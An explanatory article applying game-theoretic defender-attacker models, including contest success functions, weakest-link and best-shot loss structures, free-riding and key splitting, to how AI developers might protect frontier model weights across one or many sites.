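# Defender-attacker resource allocation models for protecting many versus few assets, applied to frontier AI weights

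## The problem and the basic model

Defender-attacker resource allocation models are mathematical models of how to divide a limited protection budget among assets that an opponent may attack. The defender can keep everything of value in one heavily guarded place, or spread it over several places and guard each less well. A bank faces this choice when it decides between one strong vault and several weaker ones.

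The problem is hard because the opponent can adapt. Unlike a storm, a burglar may respond to defences by going next door, bringing better tools or giving up. Researchers therefore use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *A review of attacker-defender games* (Hunt and Zhuang, 2024) covered 127 journal articles from a span of fifteen years. Whether a single vault or a dispersed arrangement is safer depends on a few assumptions, and a small model is enough to show where they affect the result.

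### What a thief of weights takes

The assets to protect now include frontier AI models, meaning models at or beyond the best capabilities of their time. A model consists of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), explains that a thief would want the weights because they condense everything that went into training: the data, the algorithms and the computing. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, whereas RAND put the cost of running a finished model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A thief also needs the model's architecture, but that is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the weights may reveal it. Whoever holds the weights can run and adapt the model with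 no research of their own, as *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out, and the developer's monitoring and restrictions no longer apply.

A thief who steals model weights copies the file and leaves the original in place. The developer's service runs as before, so the theft may go unnoticed. The owner loses its lead and may be harmed by what the thief does with the model. The owner also cannot reverse the theft, because even if police seize a disk of weights, nobody can show that it was the only stolen copy. If the thief posts the file online, the developer loses control of the model, as Khawam (2026) describes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* for models that developers publish on purpose. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and arguably two, citing press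 reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

A second copy stored elsewhere preserves an asset if an attacker destroys the first, but it also gives an attacker who wants to copy the asset another place to break into.

### Three meanings of "many"

Holding an asset at many sites can mean three different things, and they have different consequences.

"Many assets" can mean many copies of one model. A developer rarely keeps its weights in one place, and RAND lists five environments that need protection: training, research, internal use, the public service, and installations where another organisation runs the model. Each full copy contains all the weights, so an attacker needs to steal only the least protected one. RAND's catalogue of routes to theft includes "Additional (less secure) copies", and RAND recommends that even a modestly secure developer keep its copies on a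 limited number of monitored systems.

"Many assets" can mean many different models. Each theft then yields only one model, and the damage depends on how much the models differ. If they are substitutes, so close in capability that stealing one gives most of the value of stealing any other, the attacker again needs only one success.

Many assets can also mean many independent owners. Each owner decides on and pays for its own protection, with its own budget, staff and suppliers, and weighs the harm to itself, which may be a small part of the total.

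The numbers of copies, models and owners can vary separately. If a developer runs one model in ten data centres, there are many copies but only one model and one owner. If it lets a customer run the model on the customer's own machines, a second organisation has to guard the same model. If three rival developers have one model each, there are three models and three owners, and probably dozens of copies.

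### The basic model

A defender has a total budget B and n sites, where a site is any separately defended place or organisation that holds an asset. It spends d on the defence of each site, so an even split gives d = B/n. An attacker spends effort a on a site, at a cost of c per unit, and succeeds with probability p. Success brings the attacker a prize worth V and costs the defender a loss L. From an attack on one site the attacker expects

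pV − ca

and the defender expects to lose pL. V and L need not be equal. A government that steals a model to help its own industry may gain far less than the public would lose if the model then spread to criminals.

Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, set up a general version of this game in which the attacker and defender each place their own value on each target. They assume that an attack without effort never succeeds, that enough defence pushes p towards zero, and that both sides get less from each further unit they spend. They caution that the quantities are hard to estimate and offer their model for qualitative insight. The numbers below are illustrative for the same reason.

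### Contest success functions

The model still needs a formula for p. Economists call this formula a contest success function. It gives each player's probability of winning as a function of all players' efforts (Skaperdas 1996, *Contest success functions*). Two forms are enough for most purposes.

The ratio form is

p = a/(a + d).

A defender has a budget of 12 and an attacker spends 4. If the defender spends the whole budget on a single vault, the attacker succeeds with probability 4/(4 + 12), or 25%. If the defender splits it evenly over three sites, each has a defence of 4, and the attacker succeeds at whichever it picks with probability 4/(4 + 4), or 50%.

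Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields*, call this the lottery form, because each unit of effort works like a ticket in a draw. Several derivations support this choice, and Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya review them in *Contest Functions*. In one, each side's effort is multiplied by a random shock, and the side with the higher result wins. If the shocks follow an exponential distribution, this gives the ratio form. A more general version raises both efforts to a power μ, and luck matters less as μ increases. Raising μ from 1 to 2 lowers the attacker's chance against the vault from 25% to 10%. As μ approaches infinity, the side that exerts more effort becomes certain to win.

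The exponential form is

p = exp(−kd),

where exp(x) means the constant e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k measures how much each unit of defence achieves. Let k be 0.25. The vault with a defence of 12 then falls with probability exp(−3), about 5%, and a site with a defence of 4 falls with probability exp(−1), about 37%. Each unit removes about 22% of whatever risk remains. Independent layers of protection behave in this way: if each layer stops half of all attempts, two layers let through a quarter and four let through a sixteenth.

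The attacker's effort does not appear in the exponential form, which therefore suits an attack of fixed strength. It has a close relative that does include effort. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, contrasted the ratio form with one in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts:

p = 1/(1 + exp(k(d − a))).

When defence far exceeds attack, this is almost exactly exp(−k(d − a)), so the risk again shrinks exponentially as d grows.

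The two forms diverge at high spending. If the defender doubles the vault's defence from 12 to 24, the attacker's chance of success is 14% under the ratio form and about 0.25% under the exponential form.

### Who moves first

In a simultaneous game, each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. Zhuang and Bier note that the two decisions may be months apart, as long as neither side knows what the other has chosen. The oldest model with many sites is the Colonel Blotto game, which Émile Borel introduced in 1921. Two players each divide a fixed force among several battlefields without seeing the other's division. The solution of a simultaneous game is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices where neither side would gain by changing only its own choice.

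In a sequential game, the defender commits to a defence, and the attacker observes it and responds. This allows the defender to spend enough to deter an attack. For example, consider a ratio-form model with one site, where the prize is worth V = 4 to the attacker, the defender's loss is L = 16, both sides pay 1 per unit of effort, and the defender chooses how much to spend instead of having a fixed budget. If they move simultaneously, the defender spends 2.56, the attacker spends 0.64, and the attack succeeds one time in five. The defender's total cost, spending plus expected loss, is 5.76. If the defender moves first, it spends 4. Any attack would then cost more than its expected gain, so the attacker stays away and the defender's total cost is 4.

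The same spending of 4 is not an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because a defender who expected no attack would want to save the money, and an attacker who foresaw this would attack. The defender's advantage from moving first depends on being able to commit to the spending and on the attacker seeing that commitment.

### RAND's security levels

The most widely used measure of how well weights are defended is the scale in RAND's 2024 report. The RAND team interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to reach a model's weights, from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-in. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defined five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can withstand OC3 attackers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions but call the levels WSL1 to WSL5.

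| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of one operation | Budget of one operation | Independent layers in RAND's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | None specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts (OC2) | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | None specified |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Two |
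| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Four |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | Eight |

Insiders fit the OC3 row only loosely, because a disgruntled employee has far less money and expertise than a syndicate but already has access. The wording is also weaker at the highest security level. An SL4 system "can likely thwart" most of the operations in its class, whereas an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. RAND judged SL5 unattainable in 2024, and the Institute for Progress (IFP) later proposed a national effort to reach it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that places both companies at or just below level 3.

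In the basic model, the attacker classes correspond roughly to values of a and the security levels to values of d. The attacker's budget grows a thousandfold between OC3 and OC5. Under the ratio form, the defender would have to spend a thousand times as much to keep the same odds. If defence works through independent layers, much less spending might be enough, and RAND's benchmark rises from two layers to eight.

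Two numbers do not capture every feature of real attacks. A state that already maintains hacking tools and teams pays much less for one more operation than for the whole programme, so its c is low. The states that RAND rates most capable can also run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and an attack with a 1% chance of success has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 independent tries. Spending on one kind of defence does not fix a weakness in another, so better software does not protect against a bribed engineer. The experts disagreed most about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

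### The assumptions that decide the answer

The budget of 12 and the attack of 4 are enough to show how much the results depend on the assumptions. We assume here that the attacker strikes only one site.

Whether dispersal is safer than a single vault depends first on how losses combine. Under the ratio form, the single vault has an expected loss of 0.25L. If each of three sites holds a full copy, dispersal doubles that to 0.5L. If each site holds a separate third of the value, the expected loss is about 0.17L, so dispersal is safer.

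That last result depends on how extra defence changes p. With the exponential form, and the value again split equally among three sites, the expected loss is about 0.12L for the sites together and only 0.05L for the vault. The vault is now the better choice, although only the formula for p has changed.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on whether they can see how well each site is defended. Suppose the three sites have defences of 6, 4 and 2. Under the ratio form, an attacker who picks a site at random succeeds 52% of the time, while one who can see the defences attacks the weakest site and succeeds 67% of the time.

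The attacker may also change its effort, which has been fixed at 4 so far. If the whole prize is in one vault, the attacker may raise its effort to 12, which increases its chance of success there from 25% to 50%. Zhuang and Bier show that extra defence can either increase or decrease the attacker's effort. The attacker may try harder to make up for worse odds, or decide that the target is no longer worth attacking.

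Finally, the strength of each site depends on who pays for it. The three sites were weak because they shared one budget. If three owners each spent 12, each site would be as strong as the vault. But an owner who bears only a third of the loss has less reason to spend 12.

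## How losses at several sites combine

In the examples so far, the attacker struck a single site. A well-funded attacker may strike several and succeed at more than one, so a model with many sites needs a rule for calculating the overall loss from the set of breached sites. The right rule depends on what each site holds and what the attacker wants from it.

### Four structures

The sites are numbered from 1 to n. Let sᵢ equal 1 if the attack on site i succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let Lᵢ be the loss if only the attack on site i succeeds.

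Losses are additive if the total is the sum over the sites:

loss = L₁s₁ + L₂s₂ + … + Lₙsₙ.

A jeweller with three shops loses the stock of every shop that burglars empty.

In a weakest-link structure, the defender loses the full amount L if any site falls:

loss = L × max(s₁, …, sₙ).

This is the position of someone who keeps a copy of a secret document in each of three offices.

In a best-shot structure, the defender loses L only if every site falls:

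loss = L × min(s₁, …, sₙ).

Backups work this way, because one surviving copy is enough.

In a maximum structure, only the best stolen item counts:

loss = max(L₁s₁, …, Lₙsₙ).

A thief with two language models of different quality will mostly run the better one, so the loss is roughly the value of the best model stolen. If all the items have equal value, this maximum structure is the same as the weakest-link structure. If one item is worth far more than the rest, almost all of the expected loss comes from the site that holds it.

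The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the terms "weakest link" and "best shot" in 1983, as Kovenock and Roberson note in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets* (2017). He was studying public goods, which benefit a whole community regardless of who pays for them. According to *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, the first term came from a system of dikes around an island, where the sea comes in at the lowest point. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, wrote the weakest-link rule as X = min xᵢ, where xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the protection everyone gets. The best-shot rule replaces the minimum with the maximum. Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, applies a similar pair of terms from reliability engineering to attacked targets. Components "in series" must all work, while only one component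 needs to work when they are "in parallel".

Hirshleifer's rule concerns effort, whereas Kovenock and Roberson define the structures by results. In their model, a weakest-link network holds if the defender wins at every target, and a best-shot network holds if the defender wins at one or more. The difference matters when sites are equally strong. A flood reaches the same height at every dike, so ten equal dikes are as safe as one. But separate break-in attempts at ten equally strong sites each have their own chance of success, so ten sites are more exposed than one.

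Sites can form a weakest-link network without being physically connected. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* gives the example of a terrorist group that needs only one spectacular attack, anywhere, to make a government's policy look like a failure. Two data centres on different continents are linked in the same way if they hold the same weights.

Many well-known models of attack and defence assume that losses at different sites add up. Kovenock and Roberson note that the sequential models published in 2007 by Vicki Bier and colleagues and by Robert Powell make this assumption. Results from such models apply most directly to assets like the jeweller's stock, and require more care to apply when each site holds a copy of the same thing.

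### Theft and destruction

Suppose an attacker makes one attempt on each site, and each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1. The attempts are independent, meaning that success at one site does not change the odds at another. With three sites, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.271. The chance that all three succeed is 0.1³ = 0.001. With ten sites, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 0.651, and the chance that all ten succeed is one in ten billion.

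If all three sites hold a full copy, the risk of theft is 0.271 and the risk of losing the asset to destruction is 0.001. Theft is a weakest-link problem because a thief needs only one copy, while destruction is a best-shot problem because one surviving copy preserves the asset. If each site instead holds a separate, equal share of the value, losses are additive and the expected loss is 0.1L for any number of sites, so only the spread of losses changes. A single site loses everything 10% of the time, while three sites lose something 27% of the time and everything 0.1% of the time.

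In these figures, p stays at 0.1 however many sites there are, so total spending grows with n. A fixed budget removes much of the benefit. With the budget of 12 and the exponential form, the vault's risk was about 5%, and each of the three sites had a risk of about 37%. The probability that all three sites fall is 0.37³, which is also about 5%. The extra copies therefore give no added protection against destruction and make theft far more likely.

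*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) describes how the terrorist groups' goal determines which side is in a weakest-link position. When the groups are hiding from intelligence agencies, they are in that position because the discovery of one plot can expose the rest. When the groups attack, the agencies are in that position because they fail if one plot succeeds. *Asymmetric Conflict* (Clark and Konrad, 2007) analyses a contest over many fronts in which the defender must hold all of them.

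Measures against one threat may therefore do nothing about the other. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) distinguishes protection, which makes a successful attack less likely, from self-insurance, which reduces the resulting loss, and gives backups as an example of the latter. A backup of model weights limits the developer's loss from sabotage but not from theft.

### Splitting a secret

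In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir addressed the same trade-off between theft and loss for encryption keys. He proposed dividing the key into n pieces so that any k of them reveal it, while k − 1 reveal nothing.

For k = 2, the method needs only a straight line. If the secret is 7 and the randomly chosen slope is 3, the line 7 + 3x has heights 10, 13 and 16 at x = 1, 2 and 3, and each of three sites stores one of these heights. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret, which is its height at x = 0, but a single point is consistent with every possible secret. Shamir's full scheme uses curves of higher degree for larger k. It also does arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number, which makes every candidate secret exactly equally likely to someone with fewer than k pieces.

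If an attacker needs two of three pieces, the chance of theft is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. The owner also needs two pieces, so a saboteur must destroy two to make the key unrecoverable, which again has probability 0.028.

| Arrangement, with p = 0.1 at each site | Chance of theft | Chance of permanent loss through sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| One vault | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Three full copies | 0.271 | 0.001 |
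| Three pieces, all needed | 0.001 | 0.271 |
| Three pieces, any two needed | 0.028 | 0.028 |

An owner can also combine splitting and copying. Levitin, Hausken and colleagues (2012), in *Data survivability vs. security in information systems*, consider data divided into blocks that are useless without the full set. More blocks make theft harder, and more copies of each block make destruction harder. With three blocks and two copies of each, at six sites, a thief needs at least one copy of every block and succeeds with probability 0.19³, or 0.7%. A saboteur must destroy both copies of some block and succeeds with probability 3%. Both figures are well below the vault's 10%, but the owner must pay for six sites as strong as the vault.

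A developer can apply this to weights by encrypting the file and splitting the key. It can then store many copies of the encrypted file, which are useless to a thief without the key. To run the model, however, a machine must ordinarily recover the key, decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of its AI chips. Anyone with sufficient access to that hardware may be able to read them there, as *CloakLM* (2026) explains. That machine is one more site, and it holds both the key and the weights. If it too is breached with probability 0.1, the total chance of theft is 1 − 0.972 × 0.9, or 12.5%. Making the key perfectly safe would only lower that to 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers, in which case 0.1 would be too low for them.

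Cryptographers can compute on data that stays split or encrypted, so that no machine ever holds the readable weights, but this is slow. *Federated Inference* (2026) measured delays roughly 50 to 200 times those of ordinary computation, before counting communication between the parties. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that the first system to run a model with 7 billion parameters this way needed about five minutes per token. At that rate, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours, and frontier models are much larger.

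A faster method gives each participant a different set of the model's layers. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) adds protection against attackers who collect the parts one at a time. At regular intervals, one participant multiplies its weights by a random matrix and its neighbour multiplies by the inverse. The matrices cancel out, so the model's output stays the same, but layers stolen at different times no longer fit together. In tests on models with about 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, making this change every 30 seconds added 3% to response time. Retraining mismatched parts into a working model took at least 60% of the data needed to train from scratch.

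The method assumes that most participants are honest and that the attacker controls only a small fraction of the machines. Those assumptions may suit a network of volunteers, but if ten groups of layers sit in one building under one administrator, whoever controls the administrator's account may reach all ten at once.

Other proposals aim to strengthen the place where the weights must come together. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) ranked a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth among the most important projects in AI security. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 facilities with strict internal partitions and one-way data links. In the basic model, both proposals raise d at the site where the AI model runs.

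### Flaws that several sites share

The administrator's account is an example of a flaw that opens several sites at once. Sites may also run the same software, buy the same chips or trust the same contractor. *Balancing theft and corruption threats by data partition in cloud system* (Xing and Levitin, 2017) models an attacker who reaches data by running a program on the same physical server as the victim's. It assumes that successes on different servers are independent. That assumption would fail if every server had the same flaw in the software that separates customers.

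If each site's chance of falling stays at 0.1 but half of it comes from a shared flaw, there is a 0.05 probability that the attacker finds the flaw and all the sites fall. If the attacker doesn't find it, each site falls independently with probability 0.0526, which keeps its total chance at 0.1.

| Event | Independent sites | Half of each site's risk shared | All risk shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of 3 falls | 0.271 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
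| At least two of 3 fall | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| All 3 fall | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| At least one of 10 falls | 0.651 | 0.447 | 0.100 |
| All 10 fall | one in ten billion | 0.050 | 0.100 |

The shared flaw makes the loss of all three copies fifty times as likely. Going from three copies to ten then gives almost no further protection against destruction, because the remaining risk comes from the flaw. The flaw also weakens key splitting, though less. The expected loss under the additive structure stays the same, since it depends only on each site's own chance of being compromised.

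Under weakest link, shared flaws seem to reduce risk in the table because each site's risk is held at 0.1. The failures then bunch together, leaving more occasions on which nothing is stolen. In practice, a shared flaw may add to the existing risk. If three sites each keep their independent 0.1 chance of falling and a shared flaw adds a 0.05 chance that all fall together, the chance that at least one falls rises from 0.271 to 0.307, and the chance that all three fall rises from 0.001 to 0.051.

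### When each site has its own owner

The models so far have a single defender who pays for everything. When there are several owners, one owner's spending can protect the others, and an owner who relies on that protection without paying for it is free-riding. In *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2003), the economist Hal Varian worked out who free-rides under different structures. Besides weakest link and best shot, he considered total effort, in which security depends on the owners' total spending, as when several builders work on one city wall.

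Suppose owner A loses 40 if the system fails and owner B loses 20, and a unit of effort costs each of them 1. The system fails with probability exp(−0.25F), where F is the sum of their efforts under total effort, the smaller effort under weakest link and the larger one under best shot. An owner acting alone keeps spending until another unit would save less than it costs. This happens when the probability of failure falls to 4 divided by the owner's loss. A would therefore spend 9.2 and accept a 10% risk, and B would spend 6.4 and accept a 20% risk.

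| Structure | A spends | B spends | Chance of failure | Chance of failure if they minimised their joint costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 9.2 | 0 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Best shot | 9.2 | 0 | 10% | 6.7% |
| Weakest link | 6.4 | 6.4 | 20% | 13.3% |

Under total effort, A's spending already brings the risk below the level that B would pay to reach, so B spends nothing. A ignores B's loss and so spends less than would be best for the two together. Under weakest link, the system is only as strong as the smaller effort, so neither can free-ride. A gains nothing by spending more than B, so B, who has less at stake, sets the level for both. Varian shows that they can also settle at a lower level, because if each expects the other to spend only 3, or nothing, neither has a reason to spend more than that.

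Varian treats best shot as equivalent to total effort, with the owner who has the highest ratio of benefit to cost making all the effort. But under best shot the example has another equilibrium, in which B spends 6.4 and A spends nothing. A's spending would not add to B's, so A would have to spend the full 9.2 to lower the risk from 20% to 10%, which would save it only 4. The owner with less at stake therefore protects them both. Chowdhury and Topolyan found the same possibility among attackers who need only one success between them. In their ratio-form model, the attacker with the most to gain may leave the effort to another whose stake is more than a quarter as large.

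The order in which the owners decide can also change who pays for security. Under total effort, if A decides first and commits to spending nothing, B will spend 6.4. A prefers this to paying 9.2, but the risk doubles to 20%. Varian concludes that the owner with the lower benefit-to-cost ratio should move first if the aim is to maximize security. Under weakest link, deciding in turn helps because the first owner can spend 6.4 knowing that the other will match it.

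A weakest-link system is less harmful when the owners are alike. If A and B each stood to lose 30, both would choose the 13.3% risk that is best for them jointly. Varian proves this for any number of identical owners. When costs differ, adding owners makes a weakest-link system less reliable, since each newcomer may have the highest security costs. A total-effort system becomes more reliable as owners join, because one of them may provide security cheaply.

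*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports laboratory experiments in which people free-rode least under weakest link and most under best shot, as the theory predicts. Participants contributed to a public good, and no attacker chose where to strike.

Varian's version of weakest link also resembles the flood more than the burglar, because only the lower effort counts. If an attacker makes a separate attempt on each owner's site, A no longer has to match B, since every unit A spends reduces the risk. With the same numbers, there is an equilibrium in which A spends 8.2, B spends 5.9, and the chance that at least one site falls is 33%. A still spends less than it would alone, because B's site is weaker.

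These optima include only the owners' own losses. If a failure under Varian's weakest link also cost outsiders 60, the best level of risk for everyone together would fall from 13.3% to 6.7%, but A and B would still settle at 20%. The law can correct part of this gap. For weakest link, Varian recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and an owner who falls short pays for the other's loss. In the two-owner example without outsiders, the standard would require each owner to spend 8.1. Strict liability, which makes an owner pay whether or not it was careful, does not in general produce the right level of effort under weakest link.

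A theft may instead harm only the owner whose site is breached. Grossklags and colleagues call this the weakest-target game, in which the attacker hits the least protected owner and leaves the others unharmed. Each owner then wants to be slightly better protected than another owner, which can lead to over-investment. Rival AI developers may face a mixture of the two structures. The victim loses its lead over the thief, but its rivals also gain a competitor, and everyone is exposed to whatever the thief does with the model.

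### Models of unequal or fading value

The definitions are harder to apply when assets are similar but not identical. Suppose two developers have substitute models, so that the theft of either causes a loss of 10 and the theft of the second adds nothing. With p = 0.1, the expected loss is 0.19 × 10, or 1.9. If the models were unrelated and the losses added up, it would be 2. The difference is small because both models are stolen only one time in a hundred. The value held at each site matters much more. If each developer held half of the value, so that each theft caused a loss of 5, the expected loss would be 1, the same as for a single vault. Additive losses therefore favour dispersal only if dispersal divides the value. The overlap between substitutes matters more when multiple thefts are more likely. With ten models worth 10 each, the expected loss is 6.5 if they are substitutes and 10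 if they are unrelated.

Now suppose that the leading model is worth 10 and the runner-up only 2. Under the maximum structure, the expected loss is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 2 = 1.18. The second term includes 0.9 because the runner-up adds to the loss only when the leading model is not stolen. If the runner-up's chance of theft rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the expected loss rises to 1.9. The same increase for the leading model would raise it to 5.1. A careless developer with a much weaker model is therefore a minor problem, and spending equally on both sites would waste money.

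This holds only if the runner-up is weaker at the tasks that cause the harm. A model that trails overall may be nearly as good at one dangerous task. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) gives an example from August 2025, when OpenAI prepared to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. On a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. Once the weights were public, stealing another model with similar ability in this area would have added little to the danger. The values in the maximum structure should therefore measure what a theft adds to what the thief could already get.

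For the same reason, a model's value to a thief can fall over time. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that models with published weights trail the frontier by six months to a year, a figure the *Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* also cites. Suppose the loss from a stolen model is 10 at release and falls steadily to zero over a year. A site that holds a copy all year and faces one attempt at a random time has an expected loss of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A site that receives its copy after six months and faces one attempt at a random time after that has an expected loss of 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. A developer can therefore reduce its expected loss by keeping a new model at very few sites and adding more as rivals catch up.

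How fast stolen weights lose their value depends on what other developers publish. If other developers hold back models with dangerous abilities, as some government bodies have considered asking them to do, stolen weights with those abilities stay valuable for longer. A site also keeps its value to an attacker longer than any one model does, because the developer will install the next model there, and an undetected intruder can copy that one too.

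## What an extra unit of defence buys

When each of three sites held a third of the value, dispersal was better under the ratio form and the vault was better under the exponential form. Algebra shows when such reversals happen. If the attacker's effort is 1 at every site it strikes and defence is measured in the same unit, the earlier budget of 12 against an attack of 4 becomes B = 3. The ratio form is then p = 1/(1 + d), the exponential form is p = exp(−kd), and an even split gives each of n sites a defence of d = B/n.

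Unless stated otherwise, the numbers below use B = 3, k = 1 and n = 3, which give the same chances of success as before.

### Three cases

**A divided asset.** Each site holds 1/n of the value and the attacker strikes one site. The vault is safer under the exponential form when

exp(−kB) < exp(−kB/n)/n.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

kB(1 − 1/n) > ln n,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For two sites, kB must exceed 1.39, which means that the whole budget, spent on one vault, must stop at least three attacks in four. For three sites the figure is 1.65, and for ten it is 2.56.

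With kB = 3, the expected loss rises from 0.050L for the vault to 0.112L for two sites and 0.123L for three. It then falls with each added site, because one attack can take only a small piece, but it stays above the vault's until there are 17 sites.

Under the ratio form, the expected loss is L/(n + B) for n sites and L/(1 + B) for the vault, so dispersal always gives a lower expected loss. The difference shrinks as the budget B grows. With B = 100, using three sites instead of the vault reduces the expected loss by only 2%.

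**Theft of a full copy.** Every site holds the whole asset, and a thief attacks one. Splitting the budget only weakens the site the thief attacks, so the vault is safer under both forms and under any formula in which more defence lowers p. If the thief tries all three sites, the chance of theft rises to 75% under the exponential form and 88% under the ratio form.

To destroy every copy, the attacker must strike all n sites and succeed at each. Under the exponential form, the chance of this is exp(−kB/n) raised to the power n, which is exp(−kB), the same as the vault's risk. Under the ratio form, it is 1/(1 + B/n)ⁿ. Expanding (1 + B/n)ⁿ gives 1 + B plus further positive terms, so the chance is always below the vault's 1/(1 + B).

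| Case | Exponential form (vault, three sites) | Ratio form (vault, three sites) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided asset, one site struck | Vault safer if kB(1 − 1/n) > ln n (0.050L, 0.123L) | Dispersal safer (0.250L, 0.167L) |
| Full copies, theft from one site | Vault safer (0.050L, 0.368L) | Vault safer (0.250L, 0.500L) |
| Full copies, all must be destroyed | Tie (0.050L, 0.050L) | Dispersal safer (0.250L, 0.125L) |

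### Why the curve matters

Moving an asset divided among n sites into one vault puts n times as much at stake in a single attack, but it also gives the vault n times the defence of each site. The move helps only if the extra defence cuts the attacker's chance of success by a factor of more than n. Combining three sites, for example, triples the defence from 1 to 3. Under the ratio form, this cuts the chance from 50% to 25%, a factor of two, which is less than the required three. Under the exponential form, it cuts the chance from 37% to 5%, a factor of more than seven.

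Under the exponential form, each unit of defence removes the same share of the remaining risk, 63% when k = 1, wherever the defender spends it. Three units on one copy therefore leave the same risk of total destruction as one unit on each of three copies. Under the ratio form, the first unit at a site removes half of the remaining risk and the third removes only a quarter, so a unit removes a larger share at a site that has little defence.

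These ratio-form results depend on luck playing a large part. If both efforts are squared (μ = 2), the attacker's chance of success is 10% at the vault and remains 50% at a small site. The vault is then safer for a divided asset, with an expected loss of 0.10L compared with 0.17L for the small sites. It is also slightly safer against destruction. For a divided asset with μ = 2, the vault has the lower expected loss whenever B exceeds the square root of n.

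The expected loss also depends on the number of strikes. If the attacker attacks all three parts of a divided asset with an effort of 1 each, the expected loss under the plain ratio form is 0.5L, twice the vault's. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker–Defender Game with Budget Constraints* finds that a defender who wrongly plans for an attack on only one target suffers higher expected losses.

An attacker with a fixed total effort would have to spread it across the sites. Hausken and Levitin (2008) analyse this case with the ratio form in *Efficiency of Even Separation of Parallel Elements with Variable Contest Intensity*. Each of three sites has a defence of 1 against an attack of one third, so each falls with probability 25%, the same as the vault. If the asset is divided among the sites, splitting gains nothing, and any cost of separating them makes it a loss. If one surviving copy is enough,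 three copies reduce the risk from 25% to 1.6%. Under their condition for separation to be worthwhile, a defender with three times the attacker's resources could spend up to two thirds of its budget on separating two copies and still face a lower risk than with one.

Hausken and Levitin also point out that dispersal can change μ, which they call contest intensity. Missiles of limited precision can easily hit a large industrial plant, but hitting a small building is partly luck. A lower μ means that luck matters more, which helps the weaker side. Against an attacker with twice the defender's resources, lowering μ from 2 to 1 reduces the chance of a successful attack from 80% to 67%. If the defender instead has 3 units against the attacker's 2, the same change raises the chance from 31% to 40%.

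### Fixed costs and thresholds

Some costs arise at every site, however little it holds. A 24-hour guard post takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs, and three sites need three posts. Hausken notes that the cost of defence can rise in steps, for example when a target needs skilled staff for round-the-clock surveillance. The controls that SL5 demands would add further fixed costs.

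Let F be the fixed cost of a site, which leaves B/n − F for defending it. With F = 0.5, the chance of losing every copy under the exponential form is no longer the same for any number of copies. It is 8% with one copy and 22% with three. Under the ratio form it is 29% with one copy, 25% with two and 30% with three, so two copies are best. If F were 0.1, five would be best under the ratio form. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) studies this choice between buying more copies and protecting each one better.

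The rule is simpler for a divided asset under the ratio form. The expected loss is L/(B + n(1 − F)), provided the budget covers the fixed costs. Dispersal is therefore safer than the vault when F is below 1, meaning that opening a site costs the defender less than striking one costs the attacker, and less safe when F is above 1.

A threshold has a similar effect. Suppose the first unit of defence at any site achieves nothing, like a fence that goes only halfway round. A budget of 3 spread evenly over three sites then protects none of them. If two sites are closed and the whole budget goes to the third, an attack on it succeeds 14% of the time under the exponential form.

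*Modeling Resources Allocation in Attacker-Defender Games with "Warm Up" CSF* (Guan and Zhuang, 2016) examines thresholds of this kind, which spending must pass before it adds protection. It finds that if the thresholds are high enough, the defender does best to defend nothing.

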